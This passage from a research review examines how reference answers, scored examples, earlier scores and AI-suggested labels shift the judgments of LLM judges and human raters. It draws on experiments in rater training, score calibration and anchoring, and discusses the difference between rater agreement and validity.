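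Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with no labels, with true labels for the kind of system that wrote each one, with those labels swapped, and with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. A similar badge would be useful in a test of references, because it shows how much of an effect comes from attaching any label at all. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) comes closest to testing a score without a reference text. It used a random earlier score, but the prompt also included which attempt the judge was looking at. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the balance of verdicts in the examples given to a judge, but those examples were answers to other questions.

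More evidence comes from reference answers without scores. When Ye and colleagues (2023) removed unscored reference answers from a GPT-4 judge's prompt, its rank correlation with human scores on 200 FLASK items fell from 0.680 to 0.516. Removing the level descriptions instead lowered it only to 0.646. The drop without a reference was about twice the gain that GPT-4o got from a reference marked 5 on the same benchmark. The judges and prompts differed, but the text alone can evidently produce a gain as large as GPT-4o's, so the score is not needed to explain it. Later judges also rely on the text. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), agreement among three LLM judges marking Thai bar exam essays fell from 0.77 to 0.47 without the model answer. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), truncating the reference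 did not change accuracy on TruthfulQA, but removing it lowered accuracy.

Judges do not always follow the reference, though. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference. They paired each reference with one answer that matched it and one that didn't. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge would score 50% if it rejected every answer, either because the answer contradicted the reference or because it contradicted the judge's own answer to the question. Consistent with this, the errors were mainly on answers that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer.

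A good reference can also make judgments worse when a question has many acceptable answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Judges that saw only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of judges that saw neither the reference nor the article (chance is 0.5). Adding the reference beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided, probably because judges treated legitimate differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

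FLASK takes many of its questions from existing tests of knowledge and arithmetic, while BiGGen-Bench includes tasks such as writing speeches and planning trips. This may be why GPT-4o gained more on FLASK. Li and colleagues report one correlation for each benchmark, which could combine a large gain on questions with a single right answer and a loss on open-ended ones.

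## Scored examples and training for raters

A scored example is an answer to one question, shown with its score to teach a rater how to score answers to other questions. Ant Group's developers used one when they put a 4-point answer into their judge's prompt. Unlike a reference answer, a scored example doesn't help the rater with the question at hand, so any benefit must come from what the rater learns about the scale or about quality in general.

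Raters might learn from a scored example to use the numbers as other raters do, for instance by giving fewer top scores. They might also learn to tell good answers from poor ones. Either change could bring their scores closer to other people's, but only the second changes which answer gets the higher score.

### How people learn a scale

Exam boards often train markers with benchmark essays. Senior examiners agree on a score for each essay, and new markers study the essays and the reasons for their scores. The markers then score more essays and compare their marks with the examiners'. A phrase such as "clear argument with minor lapses" can mean many things, and a benchmark essay shows what the examiners consider a minor lapse.

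Level descriptions can partly replace scored examples if they describe something a rater can observe. Clark and Rooney tested short descriptions on experienced handlers and trainers of explosives search dogs, with mixed results (*Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, 2021). Two groups, of 16 and 11 people, watched 30-second clips and rated 11 traits from 1 to 5. For each trait, they rated five clips using only the numbers and then five more with a description of every level. Agreement improved for motivation and independence, stayed about the same for control and fell for distraction. The descriptions did little to make people use more of the scale.

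This is weak evidence against level descriptions in general. The descriptions in this experiment mostly restated the number in words. For example, a 5 for motivation meant "very enthusiastic to search". The raters also saw different clips before and after receiving the descriptions, so some of the changes in agreement may have come from the clips.

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 for people who assess employees. In a typical session, the trainer explains each quality to be rated and describes behaviour at several levels. The trainees watch a practice performance, rate it and discuss their differences. The trainer tells them what score experts gave and why, and the trainees then rate new performances on their own. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), an article about assessment in the health professions, also lists comparing adjacent levels among the usual exercises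 for raters. This is probably more useful than seeing only an excellent and a terrible performance, because most disagreements are about whether something deserves, say, a 3 or a 4.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that this training makes ratings more accurate. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports that Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found a gain of 0.83 standard deviations, and that an update with over four times as many studies found a gain of 0.50. The average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters with a gain of 0.83, and about 69% with a gain of 0.50.

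"Accurate" here means close to the scores experts gave the same performances. Frame-of-reference training teaches people the experts' standard, so these results show that people can learn a standard and apply it to new cases, but not that the standard is right.

*Rater training revisited*, the update by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), also found that the gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the largest gains was in Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' across the people they assess. A rater who is always a point too harsh can still get a perfect score on this measure, so the training seems to help raters tell better performances from worse ones, not just change which numbers they use.

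It is less clear which part of the training helps. *Rater training* (2017) describes an experiment that compared the components against a more demanding control group than usual. Practice ratings with feedback made people more accurate, while the explanations and standards increased agreement but not accuracy. The training may also work less well for some skills. *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* (Maniar) reports no significant effect on the assessment tools in a randomized trial with 47 surgeons who assessed suturing and knot-tying.

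Rosales Sánchez and colleagues describe evidence that training people to avoid rating errors such as leniency reduces those errors but can make ratings less accurate. This may be because raters who have learned to distrust a row of high scores will lower some of them even when everyone has done well.

### One scored example in a judge's prompt

Developers can put some of the material from a rater training session in an LLM judge's prompt. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) did something similar for human raters in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, moving frame-of-reference training into the rating form. A prompt with one scored example provides much less training, because it includes no practice, feedback or explanation of the score.

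Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested such a prompt on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question came with four answers, one of which was known to be the best. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and was counted as right only if it scored the best answer higher than each of the other three.

For each question, the researchers randomly picked another question, usually from the same category, such as mathematics or safety. They showed the judge one answer to that other question, labelled with a score out of 10. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 was right when it scored each answer once and when the researchers averaged eight scores per answer.

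| Example in the prompt | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one poor answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

Results were slightly better with every kind of example when each answer was scored once, but the examples made almost no difference when eight scores were averaged. Because averaging also reduces noise, this suggests that the examples helped mainly by reducing noise.

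Suppose that over many runs GPT-5.4 would give the best answer an average of 8.2 and the next-best answer 7.8. In a single run, the two might get 8 and 8, or 7 and 8. Averaging eight scores makes it more likely that the best answer ranks first. But if the judge has misunderstood the question and would give the best answer an average of only 7.5, averaging more scores makes the wrong result more likely. A scored example that corrected the misunderstanding should therefore still help after averaging.

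Lail and Markham improved accuracy with a different addition to the prompt, a sentence about what mattered in each category, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in mathematics. Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points with one score and by 2.1 points with eight. Adding a poor example as well brought no further benefit. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it appeared to cancel the gain, with accuracy falling from 81.5% to 79.2%.

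The example from another category did as well as the good example from the same category. If the judge had been learning what a good mathematics answer looks like, an example about safety should have helped it less.

Ties complicate the noise explanation. Without an example, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie when each answer got one score, compared with 4.5% when eight scores were averaged. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and had been settled by a coin toss, accuracy would have been about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Some ties probably involved more answers or only wrong ones, so the real gap would be wider, but much of the benefit of averaging evidently comes from breaking ties. An example might also break ties, by encouraging the judge to use more of the scale. The paper gives no tie rates for the prompts with examples, so it's unclear whether the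 examples broke ties or made the scores less noisy.

The examples may also have had no effect. The largest gain was 2.1 points, or about 37 questions, which equals the margin of error on the result without an example. All four kinds of example beat the same baseline run, but they would all look helpful if that run scored low by chance. GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time with no example at a temperature of 0, as good as its result with a good example at a temperature of 1, the setting used for the table. Averaging two scores per answer raised accuracy to 77.3%, a larger gain than any example produced.

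The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the examples shifted scores up or down. The judge saw the same example when it scored all four answers to a question. If a good example lowered all four scores by a point, the same answer would still score highest. Anchoring or contrast could therefore have been strong without affecting accuracy, and the paper doesn't compare average scores with and without an example.

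GPT-5.4, the judge, scored each example itself in a single run. If it scores higher than people do, the example scores will also be too high, so it can't learn from them how people use the scale. The "poor" labels came from the benchmark, and the judge may have given some of those examples high scores. In benchmark essays and frame-of-reference training, by contrast, the scores come from someone other than the trainee.

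### Examples scored by people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three open models, Sarvam-M, Gemma-3-27B and Aya-Expanse-32B, judged 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers then gave the models up to three human-scored examples per language and criterion, all from other questions. They also trained versions of the models on 5,683 human scores.

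The table shows averages for the three models. Spread is the standard deviation of a judge's scores divided by that of people's scores, so 1 means the judge's scores varied as much as people's.

| Judge | Spread relative to people's | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.319 | 0.081 |
| Up to three examples | 0.624 | 0.122 |
| Trained on human scores | 1.074 | 0.129 |

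The examples roughly doubled the spread of the judges' scores, and training brought it close to the spread of people's scores. The judges still ranked the answers very differently from people, though. A correlation of 0.122 means a judge's scores account for about 1.5% of the variation in people's scores.

The increase in correlation varied by model. Sarvam-M's correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.184 and Gemma's from 0.124 to 0.166, while Aya's barely changed, from 0.011 to 0.019. So examples may teach some models a little about ranking. Even a perfect judge might not have had a high correlation on this task, because people disagree about such answers too. The health data doesn't identify individual raters, so it can't be used to calculate how much they disagreed. On a separate set of questions about daily life, the correlation between pairs of people ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, depending on the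 criterion.

Examples had a similar effect on a different task in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B estimated how well English reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. The true values averaged 0.41 for the easiest test level and 0.24 for the hardest. With four examples from the same level, the rank correlation between estimates and true values across all levels rose from 0.129 to 0.263 for GPT-5.5, and from below zero to about 0.2 for the other two models.

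Within each level, however, the correlations were all below 0.04 with examples, and lower than without them. The examples showed the models what values were typical for a level, so a model could improve its overall result just by staying close to those values. This is a sensible use of anchors, but it doesn't help in choosing between two questions at the same level.

### Correcting scores afterwards

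If the aim is only to make a judge use the scale as people do, a developer can change the scores after the judge has given them. A simple method is to match the mean and spread. People and the judge score the same set of items, and the developer converts each of the judge's scores with this formula:

corrected score = M(people) + (S(people) / S(judge)) × (score − M(judge))

M is the mean and S is the standard deviation. Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 3, 4, 3 and 4. The means are 3 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are about 1.58 and 0.5. The formula turns the judge's 3s into 1.4 and its 4s into 4.6. The corrected scores have the same mean and spread as the people's scores, but the answer that people rated 2 now gets 4.6, which is further from 2 than the judge's original 4.

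The correction can therefore make individual scores less accurate. If a judge has the same mean as people and its spread is s times theirs, the average squared difference between its scores and theirs is

error = S(people)² × (1 + s² − 2rs)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A judge that gave every answer people's average score would have s = 0, so its error would be S(people)². Matching the spread sets s to 1, which gives an error of 2(1 − r) × S(people)². That is lower only if r is above 0.5. The error is smallest when s equals r, so a judge that ranks answers poorly should keep its scores close to the average.

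By this formula, the wider spread in scores for the health answers looks less like progress. If the means matched, the error would have risen from about 1.05 to 1.24 times S(people)² when the judges got examples, based on the average figures for the three models. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different models and criteria. A human-like spread is still useful for estimating what share of answers people would give a 0, but not for identifying those answers.

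Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, used corrections of this kind to make different judges' scores comparable. The judges rated recorded conversations between strangers from 0 to 10, and the human scores came from what the participants said about their own conversations. The researchers fitted the corrections on 32 selected conversations and tested them on others, using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move for one distribution to match another. Matching the mean and spread reduced the distance between judges' and people's scores from 0.69 to 0.48. Matching the lowest and highest scores instead increased it to 0.81, probably because a couple of unusual conversations could distort the whole correction.

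The correction did not change how the judges ranked the conversations, because the formula multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant. The judges' rank correlations with people, using the best prompt for each judge, therefore stayed the same, ranging from 0.09 to 0.32.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the correction, without refitting it, to 200 conversations in which people booked or changed flights with a voice assistant or a human agent. The average distance between judges' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29, but the scores remained a poor guide to which conversation was better. When the task was to pick which of two conversations had handled the booking better, no judge beat always choosing the shorter one, which was right 65.0% of the time. Individual people matched the majority of the other raters 84.2% of the time.

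Putting scored examples in the prompt can help slightly more than correcting the scores afterward, at least for some models. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a version of Sarvam-M on human scores, then fitted a separate linear correction for each of the four criteria. These corrections can change the correlation across all four criteria combined because they shift the criteria relative to one another. Fitting them to 160 human-scored answers raised the correlation only from 0.136 to 0.144, and fitting them to 40 lowered it to 0.112. Without training, Sarvam-M reached 0.184 with up to three examples per criterion in its prompt. The examples must have changed some of the model's judgments about individual answers, which a linear correction for each criterion cannot do.

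## An earlier score left in the rater's view

Raters may see a score for the answer they are rating, or for an earlier draft of it, rather than for an example that answers a different question. This can happen in automated systems that improve a text in rounds, where one model writes a draft, an LLM judge scores it, and the first model revises it if the score is too low. If the developer leaves the history in the prompt, the judge sees the old score before giving the new one. Similarly, people may rate a comment that displays its current score, or check labels that an AI system has suggested.

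### A random score from an earlier attempt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip measured the effect on eight LLM judges from 2024 and 2025. They asked GPT-5.2 for one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

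The prompt came in three versions. One had no history, one had a note calling the answer a revision, and one added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score to that note. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer, but the prompt presented it as genuine. The answers were the same in all three versions. Each judge scored every answer 100 times with each version at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempts.

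The table compares the full note with no history.

| Judge | Average shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
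| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, though two of them are only just below it. The intervals account for the small number of answers, which matters more than the large number of scores. Claude's interval is wide because the note affected some answers much more than others.

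A small shift in scores can change the pass rate a lot when many answers are near the pass mark. Gemma's scores fell about a quarter as much as DeepSeek's, but its pass rate fell further. The two increases in pass rate are within the margin of error.

The average shift was −0.23 in the 60 combinations of judge and task where the usual score was between 3 and 4.5, close to the overall average of −0.25. A lack of room at the top might still explain part of the drop, because a judge that would otherwise give a 5 can only move down. The type of task made more difference, with scores for code reviews falling by only 0.05 and scores for the other three types falling by about 0.3. Being able to check the answer against something doesn't obviously explain this difference, because factual answers can also be checked and their scores fell the most.

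### Whether the size of the earlier score mattered

In ordinary anchoring, higher numbers produce higher estimates. To test for this, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one of the creative-writing answers with earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the note only called the answer a revision, and 4.36 with the full note.

They also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. With no history, the probability was 93% for a 5 and 7% for a 4. The full note raised the probability of a 4 to almost 100%, whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9.

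GPT-4.1 may have inferred from the note that the answer had already failed, rather than being pulled toward the earlier score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so a 1 and a 3.9 both implied a failure. Earlier scores above 4 would help to test this explanation, but the experiment had none because it imitated a kind of system in which passing answers don't come back for revision.

The finding is also narrower than it looks. An average of 4.36 means GPT-4.1 was using decimals, so a fall from 4.5 to 4.2 would not have changed the first digit. In a summarization task, the size of the earlier score clearly did affect GPT-4.1's scores. The table shows its results on that task with the usual prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step through each criterion, and with a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. The last column shows how much the new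 score rose for each extra point in the earlier one.

| Prompt | No history | Full note | Shift | Rise per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Assuming a linear relationship, the usual prompt produced a score of about 3.4 when the earlier score was 1, and 4.2 when it was 3.9. The 4.2 is almost the same as the score given with no history. This looks like ordinary anchoring, in which a number close to the judge's own opinion has little effect.

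Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 follow the earlier score more closely. By the same calculation, its scores ranged from about 3.1 to 4.5. With the warning, the size of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the note still lowered the model's score by almost half a point. A developer who tested the warning only by varying the earlier score would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

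The main comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from the earlier score, because the full note also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. A judge might mark down a fourth attempt even without seeing a score. Replacing the earlier score with an irrelevant number and keeping the rest of the note would help separate these influences.

Another approach is to keep the wording fixed and change only the number. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used it with the wheel-of-fortune question and similar ones, and the higher number usually raised the estimates of six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The summarization test also used this approach. The attempt number was always 2, so the difference between 3.4 and 4.2 must come from the earlier score. This approach cannot detect an effect that is the same for every number, such as the drop that remained after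 the warning.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Infobip also has a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules, sorting messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. People had labelled 441 of these messages, and an older classifier based on Llama-3-8B got 219 right and 222 wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify them again.

On messages the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.62% of the time with no history and 22.97% when told only that this was a revision. When the note included the classifier's wrong label, the figure fell to 11.26%. The revision message alone did not lower accuracy here, so the drop came from the rest of the note, most likely the label.

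For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the note. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly (76.26%) with no history. It changed 17 of those 167 (10.18%) to the suggested wrong label, and its accuracy on the 219 messages fell to 68.49%.

The next table shows how the two changes to the prompt affected the results.

| Prompt | Classifier's errors corrected, no history | Classifier's errors corrected, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other messages, no history | Accuracy on the other messages, wrong label shown |
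|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The warning worked much better here than on the summary. With wrong labels shown throughout, GPT-4.1 classified 39.7% of all 441 messages correctly with the usual prompt and 48.3% with the warning, almost matching the 48.8% it achieved with the usual prompt and no history. Step-by-step reasoning reached only 42.4%, because it helped on the classifier's errors but hurt on the other messages.

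The warning also changed the results when there was no note to disregard. It raised the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 29.7%, and the summary's score from 4.245 to 4.500. It included an instruction to rely solely on the criteria, which may help on its own. Neither change to the prompt helped in every test, and leaving out the history is simpler when the judge doesn't need it.

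### When the earlier score is real

It may be reasonable for a judge to lower its score after seeing an earlier 2. Nothing indicated that the number was random, and in a working system it would come from a judge that had read the previous draft. If revisions usually bring small improvements, an answer whose last draft scored 2 probably doesn't deserve a 5. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

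The compliance data give this reply some support. The classifier was right on 49.7% of the messages, and GPT-4.1, with the usual prompt and no history, on 48.8%. Neither was clearly more reliable, so it was reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give the classifier's label weight. But every label the researchers showed it was wrong, so the experiment could measure only the harm from following a label. In normal use, about half the labels would be right, and some of those would presumably correct GPT-4.1's mistakes.

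The reply is weaker for revised answers. The old score describes the old draft, but the developer wants to know whether the new draft is good enough. A judge that gives weight to the old score will tend to reject the revision even if the writer has fixed the problem, and that rejection may lower the next score too.

Sometimes the label a judge sees is part of what it is rating, so its score should depend on that label. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, the judges rated a displayed decision about two database entries. Reversing the decision moved the scores of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 by more than 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the set-up. A perfect judge would also change its score sharply when a correct decision became an incorrect one.

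### Several qualities in one response

A judge can also produce the earlier score itself. When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the model generates them in order, with the earlier scores in its context as it writes each new one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) studied this in 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored news summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

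That gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the first score caused the second. A judge that forms one general impression of a summary would give similar scores for both qualities even if it scored them in separate prompts.

Changing the order of the criteria is a better test. When Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence from first to fourth in GPT-3.5's list, the rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and expert scores fell from 0.400 to 0.368. The decline was small and slightly uneven, as the correlation was lowest, at 0.359, when coherence was third. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found larger shifts when they reordered the criteria, which is stronger evidence that order matters.

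Psychologists call this kind of spillover between qualities the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared its size in LLM judges and in two human raters on two sets of essays, using a measure meant to exclude the tendency of good essays to be good in several ways. No judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected human rater on either set. On one set, the effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 in the judges and was 0.36 and 0.47 in the human raters. On the other, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 in the judges and was 0.53 and 0.59 in the human raters.

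This contrasts with the 2024 result, but the measure is unstable. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the researchers analysed them without the LLM judges, and the study's own preregistered comparison had pointed in the opposite direction. It is therefore unclear whether newer judges have improved.

To avoid such spillover, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a separate prompt for each quality in its main tests, although this takes more requests.

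### Ratings from other people

Website users often see others' ratings before they vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social influence bias*) experimented on a news site where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Lowering a rating had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

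These figures probably overstate what would happen in a rating project. Some users seem to have changed their opinions, but the altered ratings also attracted more voters, on a site where people tended to vote upward anyway. That second effect can't occur when paid raters have to score every item.

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, required all 246 participants to rate. In most groups, participants saw a scale without numbers and a highlighted section that contained the true quality value. They rated the quality with a slider and earned more the closer their rating was to the true value. Every value in the section was equally likely, so the best choice was always its middle. Some participants first saw a suggested rating at the top of the scale, others one at the bottom, and others their group's average from the previous,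 unrelated round.

Ratings averaged 2.7% of the section's width above its middle when participants had no suggestion. This rose to 5.8% with the high suggestion and 6.9% with the group average. Both increases were statistically significant after adjusting for reasoning and statistics scores. The low suggestion didn't lower ratings, which averaged 4.9% above the middle. The group average raised ratings only when it was above the middle.

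People in both experiments were more easily influenced upward than downward, unlike the LLM judges, whose scores fell after low earlier scores. The effect in the slider experiment was also small, but a highlighted section showed its participants exactly where the plausible values lay, which a person rating a chatbot's reply doesn't have.

### Suggestions from an AI system

Many projects now save effort by having people review an AI system's labels instead of labeling from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much this changes the labels, using 410 annotators across two sets of community conversations. In the main set, five people chose themes from a list of 20 for each of 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by a 2023 version of GPT-4.

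Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. The number of quotes assigned to one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4 itself. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4's average rose from 0.47 against the independent labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels did not change. The annotators may have accepted some suggestions because they had overlooked a theme, and these judgments have no agreed right answer. Either way, a developer who tested GPT-4 against the assisted labels would get a more favorable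 result.

Annotators also miss errors in tasks that have a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented values and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules to spot.

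People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Requiring people to type in the right value made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so it had little effect on accuracy. Bonuses for the most accurate participants didn't help. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

Suggestions can shift a numeric rating even when they contain no number. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. In one version of the task, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, and the translators could edit those marks. With the tool, the final number of marked errors rose from 0.45 to 1.63 per passage, the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, and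 the correlation between two people's scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533.

The lower scores may be more accurate if the tool pointed out real errors. To check whether translators accepted the tool's marks blindly, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. Translators with AI marks evidently kept looking for errors, since they found the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But they scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without marks. Both the tool and the assisted translators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, which could mean that it was the best or that the tool favoured its own model's work.

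Professional translators, at least, seem able to use earlier marks without simply copying them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked translators to review error marks without telling them whether the marks were their own, another translator's or an automatic system's. The translators left 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, compared with 62% to 67% of another translator's and about 48% of the automatic ones. They also marked many errors that the first pass had missed.

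The researchers planted false marks in one document per language pair. Translators kept 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German. A few translators account for much of the total kept, including one who kept 78.8%. Most translators usually rejected the false marks, perhaps because a mark points to particular words that they can check, whereas an earlier score of 2 does not.

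Riley and colleagues also measured how often separate groups of translators agreed on which of two translations was better. Agreement rose from 0.526 to 0.566 for Chinese-to-English and from 0.572 to 0.659 for English-to-German when both groups being compared had reviewed earlier marks. The groups had not seen each other's marks, so copying a shared suggestion can't explain the increase. Part of it came from taking a second look, but reviewing another person's marks raised agreement more than reviewing one's own.

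This is the best evidence here that real earlier judgments can improve later ones, but it doesn't show that raters need to see the earlier judgments while they work. Riley and colleagues did not compare the reviews with two independent sets of marks combined afterward, which would also draw on two people's work.

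## What agreement shows when raters share a reference point

In many of these experiments, raters agreed more when they could see a reference answer, an AI system's suggestions or another person's marks. Psychologists would call these ratings more reliable. Ratings are valid if they measure what researchers intend, which here is output quality. A shared reference point can make ratings more reliable while their validity improves, stays the same or gets worse.

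A simple model shows how. It treats each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = quality of the item + leniency of the rater + noise

Suppose the parts are independent and each has a variance of 1. The ICC for a single rater, counting leniency as disagreement, is then 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3.

### Three effects on the same ratings

The reference point might simply pull every rating halfway toward one number. If that number is 100, two people who would have rated an item 60 and 80 rate it 80 and 90 instead. The gap between their ratings halves, but so do the gaps between items. This divides all three variances by four, so the ICC is still 1/3 (0.25 / 0.75).

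Alternatively, the reference point might show raters how to use the scale, cutting the variance of leniency to 0.25. The ICC then rises to 1 / 2.25 = 0.44. This is a real gain because a score depends less on who gave it.

Raters might also reward outputs for resembling the reference. Suppose this adds a variance of 1 that all raters share and that is unrelated to quality. The ICC counts any shared difference between items as item variance, so it rises to 2/4 = 0.5. Agreement is now at its highest, but the ratings measure quality less well. Without a reference, the average of a very large panel would correlate perfectly with quality, but now half of that average's variance comes from resemblance, so the correlation drops to √(1/2) = 0.71.

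| Effect of the reference point | Quality | Shared, unrelated to quality | Leniency | Noise | ICC | Large panel's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pulls all ratings halfway to one number | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Aligns leniency | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Makes raters reward resemblance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

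### Which effect fits which experiment

In Santhanam and colleagues' study, raters who saw a human reply marked 100 mostly agreed more about chatbot replies than raters who didn't. A uniform pull toward 100 can't explain this. The 100 may have shown raters what range of numbers to use, which could have made them similarly lenient. But each conversation came with a different human reply, and raters may have favoured chatbot replies that resembled it. Either effect would raise the intraclass correlation (ICC), which the study used to measure agreement.

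Giving different references to different raters would help to separate resemblance from aligned leniency. In the example with resemblance, two raters who see unrelated references share only their view of the item's quality, so their agreement is 0.25. If they see the same reference, their agreement is 0.5. The difference of 0.25 is the share of the variance that comes from resemblance. If the references only aligned leniency, and all did so equally, there would be no difference.

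Fomicheva and Specia's translation experiment comes close to this test, but the small gap in agreement they found may be due to chance. The test would also miss any preference that all the references encourage. If every reference is long, raters may favour long outputs whichever reference they see.

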